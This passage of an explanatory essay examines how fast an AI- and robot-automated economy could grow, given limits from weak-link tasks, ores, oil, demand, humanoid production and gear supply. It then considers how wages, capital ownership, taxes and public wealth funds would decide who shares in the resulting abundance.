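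This supports doubling in weeks better than the fruit fly example does, because it counts the materials in each part. But it covers only one industry and relies on unproven components. For example, researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for hundreds of hours, not a year. Binder himself thinks chips, robots and vehicles might be harder to speed up, because they need much longer supply chains.

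Smaller machines could help with that. In a comment on the third part of the series, an engineer argued that most industrial processes run $n$ times faster when the equipment is $n$ times smaller. He estimated that a self-copying machine shop at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks. Ovens and electric motors are exceptions, and a tiny economy would still have to make full-sized goods eventually.

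### The weakest link

Many economists expect nothing like this. In Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), production consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another. A restaurant with a thousand waiters and one cook still serves few meals. Suppose machines do some tasks infinitely well, and those tasks account for a share $s$ of current costs. Output then rises by a factor of

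$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.5. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so making it infinitely productive would add only about 2% to output. Cognitive labour accounts for about a third, and making all of it infinitely productive would add 50%. With $\sigma = 0.75$, output would more than triple.

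This is a strong reason to think that AGI without capable robots would leave most of the potential growth unrealised. It is also far from Forethought's tenfold increase. The main difference is that Jones and Tonetti keep the other tasks exactly as they were, while Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI makes manual workers more productive and that office workers join them. Neither assumption is quite right, because infinitely capable planners would surely find some way to improve a building site but couldn't do physical work such as pouring the concrete.

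Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher by 2060. They consider one case in which machines eventually do everything, one in which people always keep a few tasks, and one in between. Growth eventually becomes explosive in the first case, but all three cases look almost the same for the first 75 years.

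That long delay depends on how quickly machines take over tasks. Jones and Tonetti's model assumes that this continues at its historical pace, which they estimated by asking ChatGPT. They warn that the numbers will change. In January, their private-sector figures showed machines improving at least five percentage points a year faster than people, but the March version lowered the figure to three. According to Bayesian Investor's critical blog post, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% growth a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, mainly because of earlier automation. The economy would double in 5.7 years at 13% growth and in 2.6 years at 30%.

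Binder answers the weakest-link argument by saying that people can do the tasks robots can't. If robots can do 19 tasks out of 20, the workers who used to do those 19 can move to the last one, and production can grow twentyfold before a shortage of people limits it. Jones and Tonetti consider a similar case, in which machines never learn 5% of tasks, and their formula also gives a twentyfold increase when $\sigma = 0.5$. After that, growth in their model falls to the slow rate at which people improve, whereas Binder expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

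Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, so the economy could still expand greatly even if some work could never be automated. But Binder's answer assumes that the freed workers can do the work that remains. Most people could learn to fit connectors in days, but not to maintain the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the remaining work were that kind of maintenance, production would run short of people much sooner.

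It also matters which tasks remain. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include caring for a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten, playing professional sport and rewiring an old building. These could hold back GDP, which includes services, but Binder measures physical output, and only the rewiring resembles anything a robot factory needs. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The two sides also disagree partly because they measure different things and assume different dates for full automation. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth can't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, while Binder's calculation starts after machines have taken over all of them.

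A machine can also be a bottleneck. In the discussion under the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that advanced chip production could be the main bottleneck, because extra spending might not be enough to expand such a complex industry quickly, but doubted that this would prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that builders can make up for long waits by starting more plants. His reply addresses the worry about cost better than the one about complexity. The tables put thousands of products into 398 groups, so a machine that only one company can make doesn't show up separately. Binder acknowledged that he might have missed a bottleneck for this reason.

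### Copper, oil and sunlight

Rapid growth would use up the best ore first. Average copper ore has already fallen from about 2% metal in 1900 to 0.5% today. The appendix to the first part of the series estimates how much more mining equipment each ton of metal would require in a bigger economy:

| Metal | Economy 2 times as big | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 times today's | 1.2 | 1.4 |
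| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium (for heat-resistant magnets) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

These increases hardly affect the growth rate, because mining is only about 1% of output. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year. Aluminium can also replace copper in most wiring. The estimates become unreliable around tenfold, where miners would approach ore with only 0.1% copper. Below that grade, the copper is bound up in ordinary rock and takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy to extract. The problem may be worse for gold and silver. A reader calculated that getting today's supply from common rock would cost more than the entire economy's output, although electronics makers would use less as prices rose.

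Oil is a much tighter limit. Building a second economy the size of today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain, so a fivefold expansion on oil is impossible with current technology. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

An automated economy would therefore have to run mostly on electricity, and Binder estimates that at today's costs this would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. His calculation for solar power includes four hours of battery storage, which he later agreed isn't enough. More storage would slow growth further, unless batteries get cheaper. Energy is a good reason to doubt that the economy could double in a year in the early stages, but it gives little reason to doubt rapid growth altogether.

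### Who would buy it all?

Another reader of the series argued that if every product exists because some person eventually wants it, production can't grow faster than people's wants for long. "Who is buying a car every other day?" the reader asked. Others replied that governments might build weapons or monuments without limit. The reader answered that those were special scenarios and not a normal continuation of today's economy.

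Lack of demand is unlikely to limit the first few doublings of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Whether poor people would get any of that output is a separate question. After that, demand could slow growth a lot, because people who already own plenty have less use for more goods.

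Competition might keep growth going anyway. Suppose two countries start with equal economies that could grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second and could make twice as many weapons. Binder thinks this pressure would make restraint unstable. That seems plausible for two rivals, though governments have sometimes agreed to limit weapons. Politics could also stop the build-out much earlier.

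### Possible or likely?

Vasco Grilo thinks that Binder's analyses "show an industrial explosion is possible, but say very little about its likelihood" (Grilo, 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*). This is fair, because the growth rates depend on full automation, and input-output tables don't show when, or whether, robots will be able to do all the work. Binder nearly concedes this in his series, writing that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

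The calculations still rule out some common reasons for expecting slow growth. If robots do all industrial work, growth could be fast even if factories take a year to build and copper ore keeps getting worse. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, examined nine arguments against explosive growth and similarly found most of them unlikely to be decisive. Erdil and Besiroglu considered explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence was unjustified, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks.

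The likelihood of fast growth therefore depends mostly on robots' skill and reliability, which input-output tables don't measure. If machines learn almost all factory, mining and construction work by the mid-2030s, physical output could plausibly double within about five years after that, and later doublings could take less time. If every plant still needs people for a few skilled jobs, growth could still be rapid by historical standards, but the number of people with those skills would limit it.

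## How quickly the first millions of robots could be made

In Binder's model of the US economy, the number of robots passes 20 million about four years into the changeover to automated industry. The whole world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Even if a software update tomorrow gave robots the skill to do most manual work, companies would still have to manufacture the robots, and people would have to do most of that work at first. Denain and Rivière estimated how long this would take in a study for the research group Epoch AI.

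### Current production

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time (2022–2025 trend) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't treat this as a serious forecast. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers so far have also wanted humanoids for research or publicity, because the robots can't do much useful work, and this demand probably won't reach millions of robots.

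They trust the quadruped trend more. Companies buy robot dogs for inspection and security, and Chinese makers now sell basic ones for about $1,600. In the first half of 2026, about 40% of the quadrupeds shipped were for industrial use, according to Yicai Global's *Industrial-Grade Robodogs Make Up 40% of Global Shipments in First Half*.

Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. It counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, according to INFOX.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). That is about as many as makers shipped in all of 2025. The rise from an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half to 16,000 in the third quarter implies a doubling time of about eight months, compared with about six months over the previous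 year. Growth may therefore be slowing already, though a single quarter is weak evidence.

Other firms get different totals. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates for the first half of 2026 that range from 19,100 humanoid robots shipped worldwide to over 30,000 shipped by Chinese makers alone. That gap is equivalent to only about five months of growth at the recent rate, so the disagreement matters less than its size suggests.

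### What buyers use humanoids for

More than 60% of the humanoids that Counterpoint counted in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research or collecting training data. Another 19% worked in services, such as guiding visitors. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, together about 4,000 robots. TechNode (2026) reports another count in which "industrial and commercial" uses made up more than 70% of shipments, but that category may well include shops and theme parks that pay for robots to perform.

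Services produced most of the growth in the third quarter. According to INFOX.ru, AgiBot, the largest maker, may have nearly 1,000 robots in the Chimelong amusement parks in China by the end of the year. Galbot's robots, which work in pharmacies with the delivery company Meituan, have moved from a trial to regular operation. Factories and warehouses are still mostly experimenting with robots, and Counterpoint expects their use to grow more noticeably in the first half of 2027.

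These sales show that companies can make tens of thousands of humanoids a year, but they are weak evidence of how many an employer would buy to do a job. Market forecasters expect growth to slow a lot. IDC (2026) predicts shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030. Production would need to double only every 14 months to reach that from the roughly 50,000 that Counterpoint projects for 2026. But forecasts in this industry have been too low before. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) cited a Morgan Stanley forecast of about 28,000 sales in China for the whole year. China had already accounted for more than 19,000 by the end of that month, according to IDC figures reported in Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026).

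Toyota's plans are a better sign of industrial demand. The company and its affiliates intend to put 400,000 robots into about 60 plants and to spend around a trillion yen a year on factory upgrades from 2028, according to 李, in *丰田计划在制造业务中部署40万台机器人，助力生产自动化*. The 400,000 include replacements for existing equipment and robots other than humanoids, according to The Village Україна's *Toyota планує залучити 400 тисяч роботів для роботи на своїх заводах* (2026), so it's unclear how many additional robots Toyota will buy or build. Some news reports wrongly described them all as humanoids.

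### Tanks, rubber and drones

A robot that could do most manual jobs cheaply would cause a much bigger jump in demand. To estimate how manufacturers might respond, Denain and Rivière looked at emergencies in which governments suddenly wanted far more of a complicated product. The table shows how much production multiplied each year before and after each emergency began.

| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
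|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Rubber grew fastest, but the United States still needed four years to build that industry from almost nothing, with huge government spending. Drone makers in Ukraine started in small workshops and reached more than two million a year without traditional factories. (The growth figure in the table looks too low for that, so it may cover drones more broadly.)

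From the most comparable cases, Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by between 1.4 and 2.2. If production doubles every $D$ months before the shock and $k$ is the ratio, the new doubling time is

$$D' = \frac{12 \ln 2}{\ln\left(k \cdot 2^{12/D}\right)}$$

Quadruped production doubles every ten months, or grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. Multiplying that factor by a ratio of 1.4 gives 3.2, which shortens the doubling time to about seven months. A ratio of 2.2 shortens it to about five months.

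For humanoids, they imagine that the shock comes at the end of 2027. By then, they assume, growth has slowed to a doubling every nine months and production has reached about 200,000 a year. The third-quarter shipments of 2026 were equivalent to 64,000 a year, so production would have to double about every ten months to reach that starting point, which looks realistic. Three years of growth after the shock then gives

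$$P_{2030} = 200{,}000 \times \left(k \cdot 2^{12/9}\right)^3$$

or 8.8 million a year with $k = 1.4$ and 34 million with $k = 2.2$. Denain and Rivière give a rounder range of 10 to 30 million.

The top of that range is hard to believe because it requires humanoid production to grow more than fivefold a year for three years, which none of the wartime industries in the table managed. Part of the problem is the method, which applies a ratio from mostly slow-growing industries to one already growing very fast. On the other hand, robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more to investors than tanks were. But investors can't order a car maker to switch products, as governments did in the war.

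### Factories

A company that wants to make more robots than its plants can produce has to build a new plant or convert an old one. Tesla's Shanghai factory took about eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic in China if cost is not a constraint. Ten to twelve months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more, so companies there would do better to convert old ones. Ford converted its Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

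The amount of factory space needed is large but not absurd. RoboFab, a humanoid plant that belongs to the US company Agility, covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume it will really manage 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot, close to the figure for cars. At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would take

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{0.09} \approx 110 \text{ million square feet}$$

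or about twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They estimate that 40,000 people could build these plants and that 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The second figure may be too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and the same staffing across 110 million square feet would come to almost 800,000, although bigger plants should need fewer people per robot.

These are projections from a factory that currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. Bigger plants have since opened in China. Leju has run one with a capacity of 10,000 humanoids a year since March 2026, according to Aichi Prefecture (2026), but making 10 million a year would take a thousand plants of that size. AgiBot, which had made 20,000 robots in total by September, told the Global Times (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026) that building a prototype, designing a product for mass production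 and setting up supply chains are "entirely separate challenges". The company has an interest in stressing how hard its achievement was, but a new factory does need all three before it can run at full speed.

### Twenty-two gears per robot

Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring would not hold production back. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The precision gear reducers in a robot's joints are much scarcer.

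If the world makes $S_i$ of component $i$ each year and one robot needs $n_i$, the number of robots that suppliers can support is

$$N = \min_i \frac{S_i}{n_i}$$

The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list needs 22 reducers of three types:

- 6 planetary gearboxes, for joints that bear a lot of weight, such as the thighs. The world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 robots.
- 4 cycloidal gearboxes, often for elbows. About 2 million a year are enough for another 500,000, so neither type alone sets the limit.
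- 12 strain wave gears, for tight spaces such as wrists. About 12 million a year are enough for a million robots.

The limit is therefore about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly thirty times the 2025 output. Reaching it would take every reducer in the world, and humanoid makers would have to compete for them with makers of factory arms and other machinery.

Better hands could lower the limit a lot. Tesla's current Optimus design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think such hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, or more. If the number rose from 22 to 66 and all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, today's supply would be enough for only about 210,000 robots. Finger gears are also much smaller than the others, so existing factories may not be equipped to make them. The robots with the best hands would therefore be the hardest to mass-produce, which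 could delay humanoids taking over fiddly manual work.

Many jobs need neither legs nor such hands. Toyota's ELEY robot rolls on wheels and has a two-fingered gripper, and after two weeks of practice it could fold T-shirts almost perfectly. A robot without hips, knees and ankles needs far fewer of the planetary gearboxes. So the gear limit applies mainly to humanoid robots, and factory owners could get around part of it by using robots with other shapes.

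Gear makers can also expand. Reducers need precision measured in micrometres, not the nanometres of chipmaking, and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think a demand shock could raise it 10 to 30 times. Gear makers aren't the only suppliers who would have to grow, however:

| Component | Humanoids a year that current supply allows | Increase needed for 10 million |
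|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal gearboxes | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Strain wave gears | 1 million | 10 times |
| Torque sensors and precise position encoders | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2 times |

The figures for screws, sensors and motors are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little about how many they make. But a robot missing even one torque sensor can't leave the factory, so all these suppliers would have to expand at about the same time.

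### Production in 2030

Considering both factories and parts, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, three years after the imagined shock. They consider 5 to 10 million a year plausible if gear makers expand aggressively and new factories open on schedule. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands. These figures are lower than the wartime comparison suggests, mainly because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories instead of robots.

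The lower range is quite cautious. If production kept doubling every nine months from 200,000 a year, with no shock, it would reach 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030. The difficulty would be finding enough buyers and gears to keep up that pace. The plausible range requires production to grow roughly three- to fourfold each year, which is still slower than US tank production grew in the Second World War.

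The estimate depends heavily on the shock coming at the end of 2027, a date Denain and Rivière chose as an illustration, not a prediction. If robots become reliable enough only in 2030, the expansion starts later but from a bigger base. Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary human managers and workers run everything and that robots don't help to build robots. AI that planned factories better than people do could shorten the first wave of construction. There would be too few robot workers to help as much at the start, but they could speed up later waves considerably.

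In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd (2025) expects much faster growth. He estimates that once robots can replace human physical labour, production could reach a billion a year, possibly within five years. He assumes costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production, so a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, would cut the price of a $100,000 robot to about $11,000. Demand at that price would be very high, and converted car factories could meet it because they already process a comparable amount of material.

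The weak step in Todd's estimate is converting car factories. A car weighs perhaps twenty times as much as a humanoid, so the roughly 90 million vehicles made worldwide each year weigh as much as well over a billion robots. But a humanoid has many small joints to assemble, and Denain and Rivière's figures suggest that a factory makes about as many humanoids per square foot as cars. On that basis, converting every car plant in the world would yield fewer than 100 million humanoids a year. A billion would also require about 2,000 times today's output of planetary gearboxes. Todd's figure might be reachable eventually, with denser factories and simpler robots, but five years looks too short unless AI and robots do much of the building.

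Even 10 million robots a year is small compared with the human workforce. Denain and Rivière put the number of people who do physical work in the billions. If the number is two billion, 3 million robots would be one for every 670 manual workers, and 10 million would be one for every 200. If production grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 to 10 million a year over the three years to the end of 2030, companies would have made about 7.5 million robots in that time. If each replaced four people, as Binder assumes, they would do the work of 30 million people, or 1.5% of manual workers.

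Matching all two billion workers would take about 500 million such robots. Making them at a constant 10 million a year would take about fifty years, even if none wore out. If production instead doubled every year after 2030, it would take about five years from a starting rate of 10 million a year and about seven from 3 million.

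## Material abundance and who would share in it

If companies eventually built enough robots to match the world's manual workers, and then kept building, physical goods could become plentiful. Whether most people would live better is a separate matter. Broadly shared abundance has two conditions:

1. The economy produces enough for everyone to live well.
2. Everyone has a claim on part of what it produces, such as a wage, shares in a company or a legal right to payments.

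Robots could meet the first condition. The second depends on who owns the robots and what the law requires the owners to hand over.

### Ten times today's output

If material abundance means a wealthy American's living standard for everyone in the world, Binder estimates that it would require more than ten times today's physical output. How long a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings, would take depends heavily on the growth rate.

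| Growth of physical output | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 3.3 |
| Doubles every 20 months | 5.5 |
| Doubles every 2 years | 6.6 |
| 13% a year | 19 |
| 3% a year | 78 |

The top three rows describe an automated economy that is already running. If the first doubling takes about five years because the robots and factories don't exist yet, the total rises to between seven and ten years. Binder similarly expects such living standards to be possible "within a decade or so of full automation".

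Reinvestment lengthens the wait a little. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, but an economy that doubles every 20 months reinvests half. It would have to be 16 times as big as today's, rather than ten, for people to consume ten times as much as they do now. That would take four doublings, or 6.7 years.

Tenfold output is also enough only if people divide it equally. Suppose that the economy produces $y$ times today's average consumption per person, and the government shares out a fraction $s$ of it equally. Somebody with no wage and no property then gets

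$$c = s\,y$$

times today's average. To bring that person up to $c = 10$, the economy has to grow twentyfold if the government shares half, and a hundredfold if it shares a tenth. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would need only 3.3 years more than under equal division, if it had the energy and materials. But if $s$ is zero, no amount of growth helps. In a fast-growing economy, having some fixed share matters more than how large the share is.

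If the investment boom makes physical goods more expensive at first, as Binder expects, the first years might not feel like abundance. A bricklayer would benefit, but a pensioner on a fixed income would have to pay more for a new roof, years before robots made roofs cheap.

### What robots can't make more of

Some things would stay scarce however many robots there were. Only one family can own the best house in town, and robots could copy the house but not its location. Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, imagines quadrillionaires bidding for the world's most beautiful beach. Ordinary land is a smaller problem for now, since over 400 acres of pasture in Montana cost no more than a typical American house, but solar panels and robot factories could eventually make such land valuable too.

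Human attention is also limited, and Binder expects services such as babysitting and singing to become expensive compared with manufactured goods. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo is less sure that people will insist on a human. He asks whether a patient would still choose a human therapist over an AI that matched the best therapists, never got tired and was always available. Many patients probably wouldn't, but people who go to hear a singer often want to hear a person.

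This kind of scarcity would help anyone who can sell their attention. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as those of priests and judges. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything.

### Wages when machines can do every job

Without such jobs, Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse. Their model, like Jones and Tonetti's, combines many tasks that can't easily replace one another, and machines learn the simple ones first. With the values they use for their simulations, output is

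$$Y = \frac{A}{\dfrac{\Phi^2}{K} + \dfrac{(1-\Phi)^2}{L}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of tasks that machines can do, $K$ is the number of machines, $L$ is the number of workers and $A$ is the level of technology. The wage is what one more worker would add to output. They start with $A = 0.5$, $K = 4.6$ and $L = 1$. If the number of machines stays the same while they learn more tasks, the formula gives these results:

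| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (the starting point) | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

Wages fall before machines can do everything. When machines can do 82% of tasks, there are more workers than the remaining tasks need, so some workers compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage drops to what a machine earns.

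Suppose that machines can do every task and their number grows tenfold. Output rises to 23.5, 11 times the starting level, but the wage is still 0.50, 64% lower than at the start. Workers receive 2% of all income. This economy produces enough to meet the first condition of shared abundance, but anyone who lives on wages alone is poorer than before.

Wages on the way to full automation depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the building of new machines, which makes workers more valuable as long as some tasks still need them. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise slightly before collapsing if full automation takes 20 years, but collapse after about three years if it takes five. In another scenario, AI quickly takes over many tasks, perhaps desk work, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse in that case too, then start to recover around the ninth year, once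 there are enough machines to make workers scarce again. This scenario is a reasonable guide to a world in which robots lag well behind office software.

Restrepo explains that wages are limited because, once machines can do a job, no employer will pay a person more than the machines would cost. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock for five years costs about 70 cents an hour. If its owner could have doubled the money in a year by investing it elsewhere, the forgone return adds about $3.40 an hour. Before power, repairs and computing, the limit is therefore about $4 an hour, compared with $30 for the worker in Binder's example.

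Restrepo nevertheless concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because otherwise some workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This argument is weak because those workers would also need tools and land. Restrepo's starting economy has no computing capital, and labour produces everything. In Korinek and Suh's example, the yearly return on each machine rises from 0.16 to 0.50, so workers in an AI-free zone would have to pay about three times as much to rent their equipment. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails when production also needs other finite resources.

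Land and minerals make the outlook for wages worse. If they receive 10% of income in a fully automated economy, Korinek and Suh's equations imply that a tenfold increase in the combined total of machinery and labour would multiply output by 7.9 but cut wages by a further 21%.

Better technology could offset these losses. In the example without land, $A$ would have to rise 2.8-fold to bring the wage back to its starting level, which is plausible if AI also speeds up research. So full automation doesn't necessarily make workers poorer than they are today, but their wages would no longer keep pace with the economy.

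### Who owns the machines

In the past, new machines made workers more valuable. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so owners who bought more hammers had to compete for people to swing them. Trammell and Patel argue that this competition for workers will end when robots can swing the hammers, and that nearly all income will then go to the owners of capital.

Ownership is very unequal. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About 42% of Americans own no shares. If all income came from wealth and nobody's share of wealth changed, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to 0.75, above the highest on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa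 in 2014.

80,000 Hours is more optimistic. It expects the more than half of Americans with a net worth above $100,000 to become multimillionaires quickly, but that depends on what they own. Among the poorer half of Americans, about half of all wealth is in real estate, and as Trammell and Patel note, a cheap house contributes nothing to a robot factory. A family whose $100,000 is in a suburban house might gain little, even though the same amount in shares could make it much richer.

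In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) separates two claims in Trammell and Patel's essay: that workers' share of income will fall to zero, and that, if it does, a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. The second claim is weaker, because a government could also own capital and pay everyone a dividend, or tax what the owners consume.

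### Taxes, payments and public shares

A universal basic income would pay everyone the same amount without conditions. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) points out that a fixed sum would soon become trivial in a fast-growing economy, so the law would have to tie it to total output or to income from capital. The effect of a basic income on inequality would also depend on who paid for it.

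Existing taxes couldn't pay for redistribution indefinitely. According to 80,000 Hours, the US government already taxes about a quarter of GDP and redistributes most of it, which would still provide people with income if jobs disappeared. But Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that much of this revenue comes from wages. As workers' share of income approaches zero, so does the share of output that wage taxes can raise.

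Korinek and Lockwood would rely first on taxing consumption. A household would pay tax on a robot cleaning service, but a car maker would pay none on its welding robots, because taxing those would discourage companies from building more robots. Korinek and Lockwood would tax capital directly at a later stage, if AI systems came to use most resources for purposes other than human consumption. In a simple version of their model, the best rate for this capital tax is about 4% a year. In an economy that doubled every year, the tax would lengthen the doubling time only from 12 months to about 13.

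Trammell and Patel prefer a progressive tax on capital from the start, because a consumption tax could leave the same few people owning the machines and holding the power that comes with them. Their main worry about a capital tax is that owners would invest in other countries instead. Suppose an owner has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and the owner redirects only new investment, it takes around a decade to have twice as much capital in the other country as in the first. If capital earns 100%, one year is enough.

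Land can't be moved abroad to avoid taxes, but income from land and other natural resources is only about 5% of world income. If that share held in an economy ten times the size of today's, taxing all of it and dividing the proceeds equally would give each person about half of today's average income. That would be a huge improvement for the world's poorest people, but far below a wealthy American's standard of living.

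Universal basic capital would give everyone an equal stake in the machines, and the payments from it would grow with the capital. Growiec and colleagues think people shouldn't be allowed to sell their stakes, since ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. In a fully automated economy, anyone who sold a stake and spent the money would have little chance of earning enough from work to buy it back.

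What people gain from ownership stakes depends on which assets they hold. In Growiec and colleagues' model, AI software eventually becomes so plentiful that it earns almost nothing, and nearly all income goes to the physical capital it runs on, including computer chips and robots. If that's right, a tax on AI use would bring in less and less, and a public fund that held only software companies would eventually receive little of that income.

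*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, a 2025 paper, estimates that AI profits could pay for a basic income of 11% of GDP if AI were five to six times as productive as existing automation, even if no new jobs appear. That income would be roughly $10,000 a year for each American today. If the public received a third of the profits from AI capital instead of 15%, the required productivity would fall by about half.

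### What Musk and Altman have promised

Tesla's *Master Plan Part IV* (2025) promises "sustainable abundance" and "economic growth shared by all". The only way it describes to share that growth is to make advanced products affordable and widely available. Cheap products help people who have money, but they don't give anyone an income. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, acknowledged that the plan lacked specifics, according to Axios' *Musk* (2025).

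Musk himself has promised more, predicting "universal high income (not merely basic income)" and the best medical care, food, home and transport for everyone in a post that Teslarati quotes. Robots could build everyone an excellent home, but not everyone could have the best location. The Post Millennial reports that he told Tesla shareholders in November 2025 that the company's Optimus robot would "eliminate poverty", and that humanoids would make the world economy 10 or even 100 times larger. He has also said that a high income for all belongs to "a benign scenario", with "a lot of trauma and disruption" along the way.

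Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Musk wanted the federal government to send out the cheques, and that he thinks robots will produce so much growth that inflation won't follow. That could be true once the robots are at work. But if Binder is right that goods get more expensive first, sending everyone large cheques during the early boom would push prices up further. Musk also hasn't said which taxes would fund the payments.

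Sam Altman of OpenAI once supported a universal basic income, then suggested "universal basic compute". In Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*, he describes letting everybody own a slice of a future model's computing power, to use, sell or donate. Korinek and Suh expect computing to earn unusually high returns only until companies have built enough of it, so the slice would be an unreliable source of income. Weeks, a critic of these plans, warns that private schemes could make people dependent on companies instead of giving them rights as citizens.

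Altman now favours "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund, which AI companies would help finance. Brave New Coin reports that the fund would invest in AI developers and in companies that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. This is a real way to give people a share, but Tech Policy Press calls the details vague. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that Altman described the proposals as a starting point.

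Senator Bernie Sanders has a more specific plan, in which the public would take a 50% stake in the major AI companies. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman asked to meet Sanders and said he supported public ownership but not a stake that large. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) opposes the plan and values the stake at $7 trillion. If the fund holding the stake paid out 5% of that a year, each American would get about $1,000. The fund would have to grow tenfold to pay $10,000, and even then some of the money might go to housing and other public needs, which *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) lists alongside the dividends.

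An American fund would also do nothing for people in other countries, while Binder's tenfold figure covers the whole world. Poor countries have been catching up largely by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once robots can do the work, so most of the world would need a claim on foreign-owned machines.

### Would cheap goods be enough?

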